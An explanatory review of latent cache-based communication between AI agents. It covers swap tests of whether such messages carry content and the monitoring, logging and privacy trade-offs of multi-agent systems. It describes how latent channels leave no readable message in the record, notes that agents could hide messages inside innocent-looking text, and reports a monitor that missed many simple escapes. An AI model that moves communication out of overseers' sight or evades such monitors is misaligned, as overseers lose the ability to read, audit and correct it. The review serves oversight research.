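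Later work has made the technique easier to use with different models. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) blended the caches of models of different sizes without training a converter, and the receiver started its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trained converters for six pairings of Qwen3 models. When the receiver had no access to the source material, this method beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 comparisons.

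Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used what the sender had worked out. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether it did in LatentMAS by giving the receiver the wrong cache. In one test, only the sender saw a list of four made-up facts, and the receiver answered a multiple-choice question about them. An 8-billion-parameter model was right every time with the correct cache, but only 23–25% of the time with a cache from a list that didn't contain the answer, which is no better than guessing among the four options.

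On standard tests, where the receiver could see the whole question, a cache from a different question did about as well as the right one. With Qwen3 models, any difference was smaller than the 2.8-point average gain over text that LatentMAS had reported. On medical questions, blanking out the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered accuracy by only 0.4. As with the placebo debates, most of the benefit there came from receiving something of the right form.

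*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found a larger role for content in one case. On a set of competition mathematics problems, latent messages raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15.0 points. Messages from a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so the other 6.7 depended on having the right message. For the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the gain came from having any message. Latent exchange can therefore carry information, most clearly when the receiver lacks it, but a higher score doesn't show how much it carried.

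Latent communication removes the text of the message from the record. The developer can still log which model sent a cache, which received it and when, but nobody can read the cache as they would a message. Caches also take up much more space than text. For every token, a model with 36 layers that keeps eight keys and eight values per layer, each made up of 128 numbers, stores 73,728 numbers. At two bytes per number, 1,000 tokens take up about 147 megabytes, while the plain text of all 27 million tokens from Anthropic's search would take up about 108 megabytes.

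The swapping test is one way to monitor such a channel. It shows whether a message changed what the receiver did, but not what the message meant. A developer could also train a program to detect particular facts in the cache, but would have to know in advance what to look for. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark that breaks if somebody alters a cache on its way between agents. This would help against tampering, but not if the sender itself was the problem. Tampering matters because receivers often gave the answer that matched the wrong cache, as Cheng and colleagues found.

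Zou's and Fu's teams used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so their results don't show how much frontier systems would gain. Customers who can only exchange text with a model can't build a channel that bypasses text, so the decision to use one rests mainly with developers and anyone running models with downloadable weights. Requiring agents to exchange text in sensitive work would slow the work somewhat but keep the messages readable, though agents could still hide messages inside text that looks innocent.

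### Privacy, cost and untested proposals

A full record of agents' messages would include whatever the agents handled, such as customers' details, medical files and unreleased code. Collecting this data in one place creates a target for thieves, and a company may have no right to pass on a client's data for monitoring. The monitor itself can also leak data. Reid and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models revealed private information in about 40% of meeting summaries, despite explicit instructions to protect it. Current models may do better, but a monitor that reads several clients' messages in one context runs a similar risk.

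Some of the privacy risk is avoidable. Agents can work with placeholders such as "customer 12" while a separate program fills in the real names only where they are needed. Most monitoring can then use the placeholders. A developer could also keep the senders, readers and times of messages for years but delete the content after a few months unless an alarm had gone off. But some incidents come to light late, and by then the text that would explain them may be gone.

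Companies can also compare patterns without exchanging the underlying data. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection together without sharing customer data. A similar approach might reveal a group of agents working across several companies. But fraud teams have many past cases to learn from, while companies rarely publish what goes wrong with their agents.

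The evidence for the various measures is uneven.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A model that reads each agent's actions | 凤凰网 reports UK AISI's results: it caught most complicated escapes but missed many simple ones |
| Replacing a message to see whether it mattered | Qian, Cheng and colleagues and Zhang and Emu did this in experiments |
| Fixed forms for messages between agents | Some companies use them, but Reid and colleagues give no measurement of how much they help monitors |
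| Signed logs shared between companies | A proposal for agents, using established cryptography |
| Alarms that cover agents from many companies | A proposal, modelled partly on the automatic trading halts of stock exchanges |

Reid and colleagues don't prescribe a set of controls, because the right choice depends on how much harm a system could do. In mid-2026 they interviewed companies and found few that deliberately connect agents across different parts of the business. A firm whose agents only hand over completed forms may need little more than an ordinary log. The case for recording every channel is much stronger for a developer testing thousands of capable agents with internet access. The developer can store the text at little cost and decide later which parts to read, but it can't recover messages it never recorded.
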